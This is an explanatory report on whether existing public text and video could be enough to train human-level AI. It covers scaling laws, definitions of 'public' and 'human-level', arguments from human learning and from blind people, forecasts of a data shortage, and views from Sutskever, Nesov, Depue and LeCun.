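# Whether existing public text and video could be enough to train a human-level AI system

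## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mostly on text that people have published, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Some developers now add images, audio and video. This public record is very large but finite, and the companies that build the leading models already train on much of its useful text. No one yet knows whether it could be enough to produce a system that matches people at intellectual work. Researchers disagree widely, partly because they mean different things by "enough", "public" and "human-level".

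Forecasters care about the answer because it determines which input limits the pace of progress. In *Will we run out of data?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) begin by observing that developers had so far met no major limit except the supply of AI chips. If that stays true, forecasters can project progress from chip production and improvements in method, which both have track records. If public data runs out first, or lacks something that a human-level system needs, someone will have to collect or create new data, and the speed of that is much harder to project. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) open *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* with the claim that data has already replaced computation as the bottleneck. This is a premise of the paper, however, and its experiments, on models of at most 2.2 billion parameters,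 could not establish it for the largest systems.

### How a model learns from text

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Villalobos and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a token is 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens. The model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine what it does with its input. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

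Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Almost any published writing can serve as training data, because the text already contains the correct next token and nobody has to label anything by hand. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

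Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but works poorly as an assistant. Developers then train it further, and a large part of this training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as math or programming problems, and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well it did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 attributes the reasoning ability of such models to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning complicates the question about public data because the model learns from its own unpublished attempts, but developers still need a source for the tasks and a way to score them.

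A count of training tokens can include repeats. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so a developer who trains a model for four epochs on 10 trillion unique tokens has used 40 trillion tokens in total.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

How much data does a model need? The usual starting point is a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this form to the results:

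L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants set by the fit. Researchers call the equation the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test its predictions.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because language is partly unpredictable. No reader can be certain how a sentence that begins "She opened the door and saw" will go on. A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small to capture all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the loss added when it is trained on too little text. The worry about running out of data concerns B/D^β. An infinitely large model would reduce A/N^α to zero, but B/D^β would stay the same if D could not grow.

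Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed budget C, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. A model is compute-optimal if it splits the budget between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and minimising over N shows that the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), and the best D as C to the power α/(α+β). In practice α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out, so both powers are close to one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as budgets grow.

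That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, used about the same computation to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, roughly one token per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

This result did much to make data a concern. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) the earlier advice that a developer with ten times the computation should use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, the figure is about 3.2, the square root of ten. With a hundred times the computation, a developer would use 3.2 times as many tokens under the earlier advice and 10 times as many under the Chinchilla law.

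The 20-to-1 rule is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, although people often quote it as the amount of data a model needs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses this limit and adds that a company also has to pay to run the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often train one on far more text than the rule prescribes, a practice known as overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues put the training data for Meta's Llama 3-70B at ten times the compute-optimal amount. The exact ratio also varies between studies with different datasets and set-ups, as Lovelace and colleagues note, and the law in its original form applies to text that the model sees only once.

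The formula leaves two further gaps. First, D counts tokens regardless of subject, so a trillion tokens of product reviews and a trillion tokens of surgical case notes enter a fitted law as the same number. The law therefore doesn't measure coverage, meaning whether the data shows a given skill at all. Second, L measures how well a model predicts text. Lower loss has generally gone with more capable models, but the formula doesn't specify what loss a model would need to reach to do an accountant's job.

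### What counts as public

"Public" here means that anyone can read or watch the material. This excludes private messages, company files and hospital records. Villalobos and colleagues leave such data out of their estimate of the usable stock because they doubt that developers could use it at scale, given the legal barriers and the fact that competing companies own the platforms that hold the messages. Printed books are a borderline case, since anyone may buy or borrow them but a developer has to obtain and scan the copies.

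A page that anyone can read is not necessarily lawful to train on. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a law firm's summary of the office's 2025 report, cites a footnote saying that "publicly available" is not synonymous with "authorized". US courts have not settled the matter. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists two California rulings from June 2025 that favored the developers on training, on different grounds. In one, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, the exception in US law that permits some copying without permission, but he refused to excuse copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a developer for the first time, but the product was a legal search tool that generated no new text, and Mondaq's *Third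 Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the question remains open for generative models.

Practical barriers also mean that a careful developer can use less text than a person can read in a browser. Many site owners use a file named robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may fetch. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of tokens that these files restricted for AI crawlers rose between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost none to more than 5% in the web collections studied, and to more than a quarter among tokens from the best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text. The audit *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that robots.txt and terms of service often conflict, so a developer who wants to comply may not be able to tell what the owner wants. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt. In its *Public Summary of Training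 Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes its own crawler as designed to obey the file and not designed to get round paywalls.

### What counts as human-level

How much a system must learn from the data depends on how "human-level" is defined. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the survey words the bar differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority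 of non-physical work tasks. The cost condition can also affect how much data is needed, because one way to make a capable model cheap to run is to overtrain a smaller one, which uses more text.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a lower standard, which is to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, each worth a tenth of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. They say the test is for human-level AI and does not cover what they call economy-level AI, which would need the specialised know-how of whole professions.

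This difference matters a lot for the data question. Existing text amply covers what most educated adults know, but it may cover only part of what a 90th-percentile actuary or film editor knows, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires that level of knowledge in every desk occupation. The lower bar also presents a problem. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and more text of the usual kind probably wouldn't fix that, because the limit seems to come from how the system learns.

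Both definitions leave out physical work, as does this report's question, which concerns only intellectual work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to a similar definition because "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical ones such as locomotion. The AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, includes robotics, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that this could make its definition harder to meet than one based on remote office work. The same review finds the Metaculus definition too lax in another respect, because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight. Forecasts of "AGI" from different surveys therefore often refer to different kinds of system.

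### Three readings of "enough"

Suppose everyone agreed on what is public and what is human-level. The claim that public data is enough could still mean three things.

*Enough for today's training methods* means enough for a developer who takes the public record more or less as it stands, repeats parts of it where that helps, and trains on it with current methods. A compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and about 1.2 × 10^28 operations. Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock (public text after removing what is too poor to use and adding the value of repetition) at around 300 trillion tokens, so on their central estimate there is enough text for this run. That doesn't establish whether the resulting model could do a lawyer's job.

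Public data is *enough as raw material* if a model trained on it can produce the rest of the training data needed. For example, the model might attempt thousands of mathematics problems from public sources while a proof-checking program marks the answers, and the successful attempts become new training material. Data that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data. On this reading, the public record can be enough even if it is far too small by itself. It is hard to decide what the developer may add. A proof checker seems fair, but if the developer has to pay a thousand lawyers to write exercises and grade the answers, then public data was not enough.

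"Enough" could mean enough for some learning method better than current ones. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would read under 3 billion tokens. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over 3,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because people learn from much besides reading, but it suggests that the sample efficiency of current methods (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) could improve a great deal. The claim that some better method would succeed is hard to refute, because an untried method might work even if many others had failed. The only strong argument against it would be that existing public text and video lack necessary information that no learner could reconstruct.

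If existing public text and video would be enough with today's methods, the answer to the other two versions of the question is also yes, but a no would leave both open. People who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different versions. Villalobos and colleagues expect language models to use up public text, possibly before 2030, and also expect progress to continue through synthetic data, other kinds of data and better data efficiency.

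### Why today's best systems do not settle it

The strongest current models don't show whether public text and video could be enough. They are very capable, and public text makes up a good part of their training, but developers also train them on a lot of other material. The summary for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lists material from partnerships, private datasets from third parties, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data, and examples of real-world knowledge work that OpenAI made with experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists commercially licensed and private datasets, user data, synthetic data and acquired physical texts. For the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) again names private datasets, user data and synthetic data alongside public information.

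Neither of the two longer summaries gives the share of each source. Both give the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the form's top bracket, which has no upper limit. Knowing the shares might not help much, because the professionals' examples are presumably a tiny fraction of the total volume but could still account for a large part of a model's skill at office work.

Synthetic data is only partly derived from public data, because the models that generate it may also have learned from non-public sources. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for Astra, and GPT-5.6 had itself learned from partners' data and from material that users and human trainers provided. What they contributed can reach the new model through the generated text.

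A current model's failure at a task is also inconclusive, because the public record may contain what the model needed and the training method may have missed it. Better evidence would come from training two models of the same size and budget, one on public data alone and the other on the full mixture, and giving both the same tests.

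## The case that public data is enough

Without such a comparison, people who think public data could be enough have to argue indirectly. They cite how little material human experts learn from, the abilities of people who can't see or hear, the arithmetic of very large training runs, and earlier forecasts of a data shortage that proved premature. These arguments support different readings of "enough". The argument from human experts is probably the most persuasive, but it has the least bearing on what developers can do with current methods.

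### Human experts as an existence proof

Anyone who doubts that the world's text and video contain enough to train a highly capable mind has to explain how schools and careers work. People become competent lawyers, economists and engineers within a few years, from teaching, books and practice. In steps, the argument is:

1. In nearly every intellectual occupation, some people reach expert level through schooling, reading and a modest amount of practice with feedback.
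2. The public record contains most of what they studied, including textbooks, lectures, worked problems and examples of finished work, and far more besides.
3. A learner as good as a person could therefore get from the record to expert level, or close enough that modest practice would do the rest.

People learn a profession from far less text than language models are trained on. A law student who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through about 110 million tokens in a three-year degree. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to Vladimir_Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. That is roughly 320,000 times what the student would read. If a model has been trained on far more legal text than any student reads and still reasons worse than a good graduate, it is natural to blame the way it learns.

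The most developed recent version of this argument is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought estimates that models train on five to six orders of magnitude more tokens than people do, a larger gap than a lifetime's reading suggests. It treats the gap as room for improvement: "Humans are a proof-of-concept that human-level sample efficiency is possible algorithmically."

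Forethought argues that a method that learns mathematics efficiently should also work for law, because learning methods generalise well even though trained networks generalise badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same method, learning by playing against itself. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory. If this pattern holds, one good enough method could cover every desk occupation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires.

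Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects such a method to arrive quickly once AI systems automate AI research. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes him on whether companies will get past the shortage of data: "The market economy will find a way."

People learn from so few words that it is very hard to maintain that the public record has too few for any possible learner. However, the existence of a sufficient learner doesn't show how to build one, or when someone will. A commenter in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028* grants that human efficiency makes much more data unnecessary in principle, but adds that this depends on discovering new methods, and that nothing guarantees their discovery by 2027 or 2035. People also start with brains shaped by evolution, which may provide some of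 what a model has to get from training data.

Another problem with arguing from human experts to the public record is that experts also learn from practice, little of which is in the record. A trainee lawyer gets drafts back covered in corrections, watches a senior colleague decide what to leave out of a letter, and sometimes loses an argument in front of a judge. The argument therefore has to be that the record *plus practice* is enough, and how much this weakens the case for public data depends on the field. Self-taught programmers come close to a clean test of whether public material plus practice is enough, since they can learn from that material and run their code to see whether it works. Self-taught litigators are much rarer, though licensing rules explain part of that.

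Even with a learner as efficient as a person, Forethought expects AI companies to need new data from real workplaces for most jobs. It imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras. The recordings, which would not be public, would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought also concedes that limits on data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs and might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and that training from scratch may never become as efficient as human learning. According to Transformer, optimists and sceptics broadly agree that AGI will take new discoveries. So the argument from human experts supports only the claim that public data is enough for some better learning method, and its best-known recent defenders would still add new data.

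### What blind and deafblind people show

Proponents argue that text could be enough even though a model trained on it has never seen or heard anything, which is a common reason for doubt. In their view, intellectual thought consists largely of relations, such as what causes what and which step follows from which, and text records these relations in great detail. They also point out that people blind from birth are not less intelligent for it. If someone can become a capable mathematician or lawyer without ever having seen anything, sight can't be a precondition for that kind of thought.

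Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and later earned a degree and wrote books. Evolution is very unlikely to have produced a separate way for deafblind people to develop intelligence, because almost no deafblind ancestors survived to have children. The parts of the brain that make people intelligent therefore seem able to develop without a full set of senses.

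Pictures also carry little of this kind of information for their size. A megabyte of plain text is about a million characters, or roughly 170,000 English words, from which a student could learn a good deal of contract law. A megabyte of uncompressed colour pixels is one square picture less than 600 pixels on a side, from which the student could learn very little of it.

The weakness of the argument is that blind and deafblind people have other senses. Keller could feel objects, smell them, and sense the position and movement of her own body. When she pushed something, she felt it move, which is one way people learn about cause and effect. Her brain, like sighted people's, may also have had innate structures for recognising objects and other agents. A closer human counterpart to a text-only model would be a child with no sense of touch or of its own body, and such a child might not develop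 normally. The evidence from people deafblind from birth is also weaker, because the condition is rare and often comes with other medical problems.

The argument supports only a narrower claim, that sight and hearing are not necessary for high intelligence in a learner that has a body and an evolved brain. This removes one objection to the idea that some better learning method could succeed on text. It is not evidence about current methods, which may need pictures to learn what a blind person learns by touch.

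The argument also matters less for public data as a whole than for text alone, because public data includes a great deal of video, which developers can use to supply sight and sound. Some intellectual jobs need these senses anyway. A brilliant deafblind person may still be unable to edit a film, and the test for human-level AI by Hendrycks and colleagues includes visual processing. Touch and the experience of acting on things, both of which blind people have, are much harder to find in published material.

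### The arithmetic of very large training runs

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again or train a larger model on it. Some people therefore argue that today's methods face no literal data wall. They claim that public text would be enough even for $100 billion training runs, and that developers will run out of money or chips first.

Repetition goes further in this calculation than one might expect, because computation grows with the square of the data. If the developer keeps a fixed ratio of r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and the rule C ≈ 6ND becomes

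C ≈ 6D²/r.

Training a model four times as large on four passes through the same text takes 16 times as much computation as training the original model on one pass. Sixteen passes with a model 16 times as large take 256 times as much.

The $100 billion claim looks reasonable on this basis. Vladimir_Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that a training system costing $140 billion in 2028 could train a model with about 5 × 10^28 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens, which a developer could reach with four passes through 100 trillion tokens of text. In 2023 experiments, about four passes worked almost as well as four times as much new text.

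*Musings on Text Data Wall* (2024) extends the calculation to 20 passes through 100 trillion tokens. Repetition seems to raise the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so the essay assumes 150 tokens per parameter. This gives a model with 13 trillion parameters that would take about 1.6 × 10^29 operations to train, around 10,000 times as many as the original GPT-4. A training system built from Nvidia's B200 chips would cost about $800 billion and draw about 30 gigawatts.

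All of this depends heavily on the ratio r, which *Musings on Text Data Wall* says could be from 20 to 200 at large scale. Many recent models are sparse, using only a small part of their parameters for each token. Nesov cites measurements in which a model that uses one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. He multiplies the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta measured for Llama 3 by six to get 240. The same run of 5 × 10^28 operations would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes through 100 trillion. He thinks that much repetition might work to some extent, "but probably not that well", and he expects natural text to run out around the end of the decade.

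Developers can also partly compensate for limited data by training larger models. Epoch AI calculated that the gain from enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens would level off at the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. The Chinchilla law roughly explains this figure. If α and β are about equal, then in a compute-optimal model the loss from limited size, A/N^α, is about equal to the loss from limited data, B/D^β. Eliminating the loss from limited size would therefore halve the avoidable loss. If both exponents are about 0.3, compute-optimal scaling lowers the avoidable loss in proportion to C^(−0.15), so halving it that way takes about 100 times the compute. A developer who enlarged only the model would need far more compute than that to get most of the benefit, because the model would no longer be compute-optimal.

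This arithmetic only partly answers whether public data is enough for today's training methods. It suggests that a developer could spend $100 billion on training with public text and still get something for the money, but counting tokens and operations can't show whether the resulting model would match a good accountant. Nesov doesn't promise that it would. Writing in 2025, he thought that further progress could take decades if pretraining at the scale of about 2030 didn't reach the crucial abilities and training models to reason didn't create sufficiently general new ones. He treated the reach of that reasoning training as the main unknown.

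### Forecasts that moved

Forecasters have already pushed back the predicted date of a data shortage once, which gives some reason for optimism. In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that developers would have fully used high-quality text by 2024, though Fortune (2024) reported the original cutoff as 2026. Epoch's 2024 analysis moved the date to about 2028. This suggests that researchers found ways to get more out of existing data when they needed to, and that the date will probably move later again as scarcity gives them even stronger reasons to do so.

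Two findings explain the change, and neither depended on people writing more text. Epoch had assumed that about half of all high-quality data came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which put the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from several passes over the same data raised it by another factor of two to five.

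The slip in the date is less of a failed prediction than it first appears. Epoch AI said in 2022 that its conclusions assumed no major innovations in data efficiency, and it called its assumptions unrealistic. More importantly, the two corrections together made the estimated usable stock 10 to 25 times larger but moved the date by only about four years, which implies that training sets roughly double in size every year. At that rate, another tenfold increase in the stock would delay the date by a little over three years, and developers have already used the gains from filtering and repetition. The date can also move earlier. Epoch calculates that developers would use up the stock by 2025 if they overtrained their models by a factor of 100.

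Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2024 analysis, told Fortune, "There is a serious bottleneck here," but he and his co-authors expect developers to overcome it. They aren't optimistic about using today's methods on public text alone, but that text could be enough if developers use it to generate synthetic data or find methods that learn from it more efficiently.

New training methods may also have compensated for a shortage of data more recently. Forethought argues that a shortage of high-quality internet data held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This example is more ambiguous because, although developers build some reinforcement learning tasks from existing software, they also pay experts to design tasks and demonstrate solutions, which adds knowledge that the public record may not have contained.

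## The case that public data will run short first

Many researchers accept that public text contains the right kind of material but doubt there is enough of it. Present methods need several times more text for each clear improvement, and the amount people write does not grow several-fold each year. On this view, a shortage of data will limit progress while models are still below human level.

### Why computation outruns writing

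Models have generally become more capable as their loss has fallen. In the Chinchilla law, the part of the loss that comes from limited data is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. If β is about 0.3, halving this term takes about ten times as many tokens, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

Computing power has grown fast enough to use such increases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power for all uses grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, though it warns that this is too little evidence for a stable trend. For the largest training systems alone, *Slowdown After 2028* estimates a 160-fold increase between 2022 and 2026, or about 3.55-fold a year.

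The compute-optimal amount of text grows with the square root of computation. A developer whose computation quadruples every year therefore needs twice as much text every year, and 32 times as much after five years. People who make this argument assume that the stock of human writing grows by only a few per cent a year. At 5% a year, the stock would be 28% larger after five years, and even at 20% it would be only 2.5 times as large.

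So demand for data overtakes the public supply at some point, unless computation stops growing or developers change their methods. The last step of the argument, that this happens before models reach human level, doesn't follow from the growth rates.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this view in December 2024, while accepting an award at NeurIPS, an AI research conference. A Reuters report, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024), quotes his prediction that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was that computation is growing but "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet". People add to the internet every day, so this is not literally true, but his argument only requires the growth to be slow.

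The rest of the talk was less gloomy than those lines suggest. In a transcript posted online, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever calls data "the fossil fuel of AI" and says the field has reached peak data, but adds that the existing data will still take it quite far. He mentions AI agents, synthetic data and using more computation to answer questions as things people were trying next. He also shows a graph of brain mass against body mass, on which early human relatives follow a different slope from other mammals, and takes it as a sign that biology found another way to scale. He has no doubt that researchers will find one too. He was predicting the end of one training recipe, and he expected superintelligence to come eventually.

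### Text and money running out together

Nesov expects natural text to run out around the time spending on training can no longer rise. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he attributes part of the growth in computation to better chips, which deliver about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and most of the rest to developers spending about 2.35 times as much each year on their largest training systems. At that pace a single system would cost about $770 billion in 2030. He thinks this probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

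If spending levels off, computation will grow only as fast as chips improve. Nesov expects training computation to increase 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and a second increase of that size would take until about 2050 at the slower rate. During that second increase, developers would have no large reserve of unused text.

A plateau in spending would also make the shortage of text grow more slowly. If computation grew 1.4-fold a year, the compute-optimal amount of text would grow by about 18% a year, whereas it had been nearly doubling. A commenter under the essay expects that if growth in computation slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to carry out much larger training runs.

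Nesov thinks text will run out sooner than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies, because sparse models need many more tokens per active parameter. The January 2025 paper behind his sixfold figure also found that sparse models reached a lower loss than ordinary ones for the same computation. A less sparse model, with one in eight parameters active, needed only about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model.

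The Chinchilla law suggests why sparse models need more text. Let N be the number of active parameters, and suppose that the inactive ones make the model perform as if it were k times larger than N. The computation still depends only on the active parameters, so C ≈ 6ND as before, but the loss becomes

L = E + A/(kN)^α + B/D^β

The extra parameters reduce the loss from limited model size without adding computation. Limited data then accounts for more of the remaining loss, so the developer does better with fewer active parameters and more tokens. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises by the factor k, and the text needed for a given budget rises by the square root of k.

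Nesov applies the measured ratios to a run of 4 × 10^27 operations, which he thought possible in 2026. An ordinary model at 40 tokens per parameter would need about 160 trillion tokens, and a sparse model that used one parameter in 32 would need about 400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. The training set for Meta's Llama 4 Scout had 40 trillion tokens, so five passes through it would supply 200 trillion, half of what the sparse model would need. Sparse models may also stop benefiting from repeated data sooner. In lecture slides, Tramel (2026) puts the useful limit at about two passes, compared with four for ordinary models.

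The calculation is rough, since it multiplies a ratio that Meta measured on its own data by a factor from a separate study. The sixfold higher ratio also brings the date only about 17 months closer, because a run with one-sixth the computation uses up the same text, and computation is growing 3.55-fold a year. Sparse models need more text because they get more out of each operation, so a developer who is short of text can build a less sparse model and give up some of that efficiency.

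### Paying for more data

If free text is running out, companies can pay for more. In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), the OpenAI researcher Will Depue called for data collection on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. He describes the internet as a "one-time civilizational subsidy" to AI, because people spent decades unintentionally producing an ideal training set that developers got free. He thinks developers will soon have used up what it offers for pretraining. Reinforcement learning gave them some relief because it could use mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check, but he says hard problems of this kind are running out too.

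Depue estimates that spending on outside data suppliers is roughly $7 billion a year and predicts that it will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. He would start with a census of existing data, predict what the models of 2030 will still do badly, and work backwards to what companies should collect now. He also suggests buying whole companies for their data, persuading important firms to stop deleting their records, and running businesses at a loss for the data they generate.

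Depue's argument is only partly about quantity. He wants more of what developers already train on, such as hard mathematics problems and good web text, but his case rests mostly on the need for knowledge that nobody has published. He believes the best models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at software engineering if they had comparable training data for those fields. He doesn't test this, but he observes that models are nearly always weakest where the web has little material.

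His plan also depends on the owners of private data cooperating. A commenter under the essay expects most large companies to refuse, because selling their specialised knowledge would give away their advantage. The commenter also says many publishers now regret the deals they made with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and would prefer models that learn while working inside a customer's systems, without passing anything back to the developer.

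Depue thinks that current methods, pretraining and reinforcement learning, are enough to automate most knowledge work once the data exists, given minor improvements and more computation. He expects the supply of data to determine how fast that happens. On his account, public data is therefore not enough for these methods, but public and private data together could be.

### Slowing down and stopping short

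People often confuse the claim that progress slows when new text runs short with the claim that progress stops before models reach human level. The growth rates support the first claim well, at least for pretraining. Sutskever, Nesov and Depue all defend some version of it, and none of them predicts a permanent stop.

Nesov writes in a short forum post that if, by 2027–2029, models haven't crossed the thresholds that would transform the economy, slower scaling reduces the chance of crossing them in any given year after that. He gives no figures, but if the chance fell from 10% a year to 3%, for example, the average wait would rise from 10 years to about 33, long enough for many people to feel that progress had stopped.

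*The Data Wall is Important*, a post written when the best models were at about GPT-4's level, takes the second claim more seriously. It argues that people who extrapolate from past progress ignore that training data, one of the inputs to that progress, is running out. If nobody finds a way round the shortage, it could be very hard to make systems much stronger than they were then. The post also gives a reason to discount AI companies' confidence, which is that they would want to reassure investors whether or not they had solved the problem. That is still a fair point, but systems did get much stronger, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Either developers had not yet run short of data when the post appeared, or they found a way round the shortage.

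The strongest reply to the second claim is that it depends on how much data human level requires, and nobody has measured that. Someone would have to train a human-level system with the method in question to measure it. Until then, the most that a forecaster can do with the Chinchilla law is to guess the loss at which human-level ability would appear, call it L*, and solve for the data. For a model so large that its size no longer matters, this gives

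D = (B/(L* − E))^(1/β)

With β at 0.3, an error of a factor of two in the gap L* − E changes the estimated number of tokens about tenfold, and an error of a factor of four changes it about a hundredfold. A forecaster could easily be uncertain by a factor of four, so the estimate might run from 30 trillion tokens to 3,000 trillion. The effective stock, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 300 trillion, would be in the middle of that range. Any choice of L* is also hard to justify, because two models with the same loss after pretraining can differ greatly in ability after further training.

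Without such a figure, people rely on judgement. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, expects the scaling laws to keep holding and developers to train models with 100 to 400 times more computation, probably by 2029–2031. It describes this increase as slightly larger than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but still calls it "plausibly not enough", even for a system that could also keep learning after release.

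*Slowdown After 2028* argues that if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a base model already has, then the limits of pretraining are also the limits of the finished system. Nesov cites a 2025 experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than base models with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training made correct answers more frequent without making many new problems solvable.

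The experiment used short training runs of 150 to 450 steps, and Nesov said that longer training might create new abilities, as it did in AlphaZero. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Sutskever said in November 2025 that, from what he had read on Twitter, companies were spending more computation on it than on pretraining. The early result is therefore weak evidence about current models, and it can't show that they will stop short of human level.

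In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever put less weight on the supply of text than he had before. He still called data "very clearly finite", but he noted reports that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said the more fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, a better way of learning from existing text would help more than doubling the amount of it.

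## The case that public data leaves out what matters

A better way of learning helps only if the data contains what the system has to learn. Some researchers think published material lacks something essential that even a thousand times more of it wouldn't supply, though they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks text leaves out most of the physical world, which children learn about through their senses. Richard Sutton and David Silver think no record of other people's behaviour can replace acting and seeing what happens. A more practical complaint is that people publish finished work but rarely the process behind it.

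### The bytes that reach a child's eyes

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He supports his view with a calculation, which he set out in 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*:

- A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens. At 2 bytes per token that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through.
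- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex.

On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

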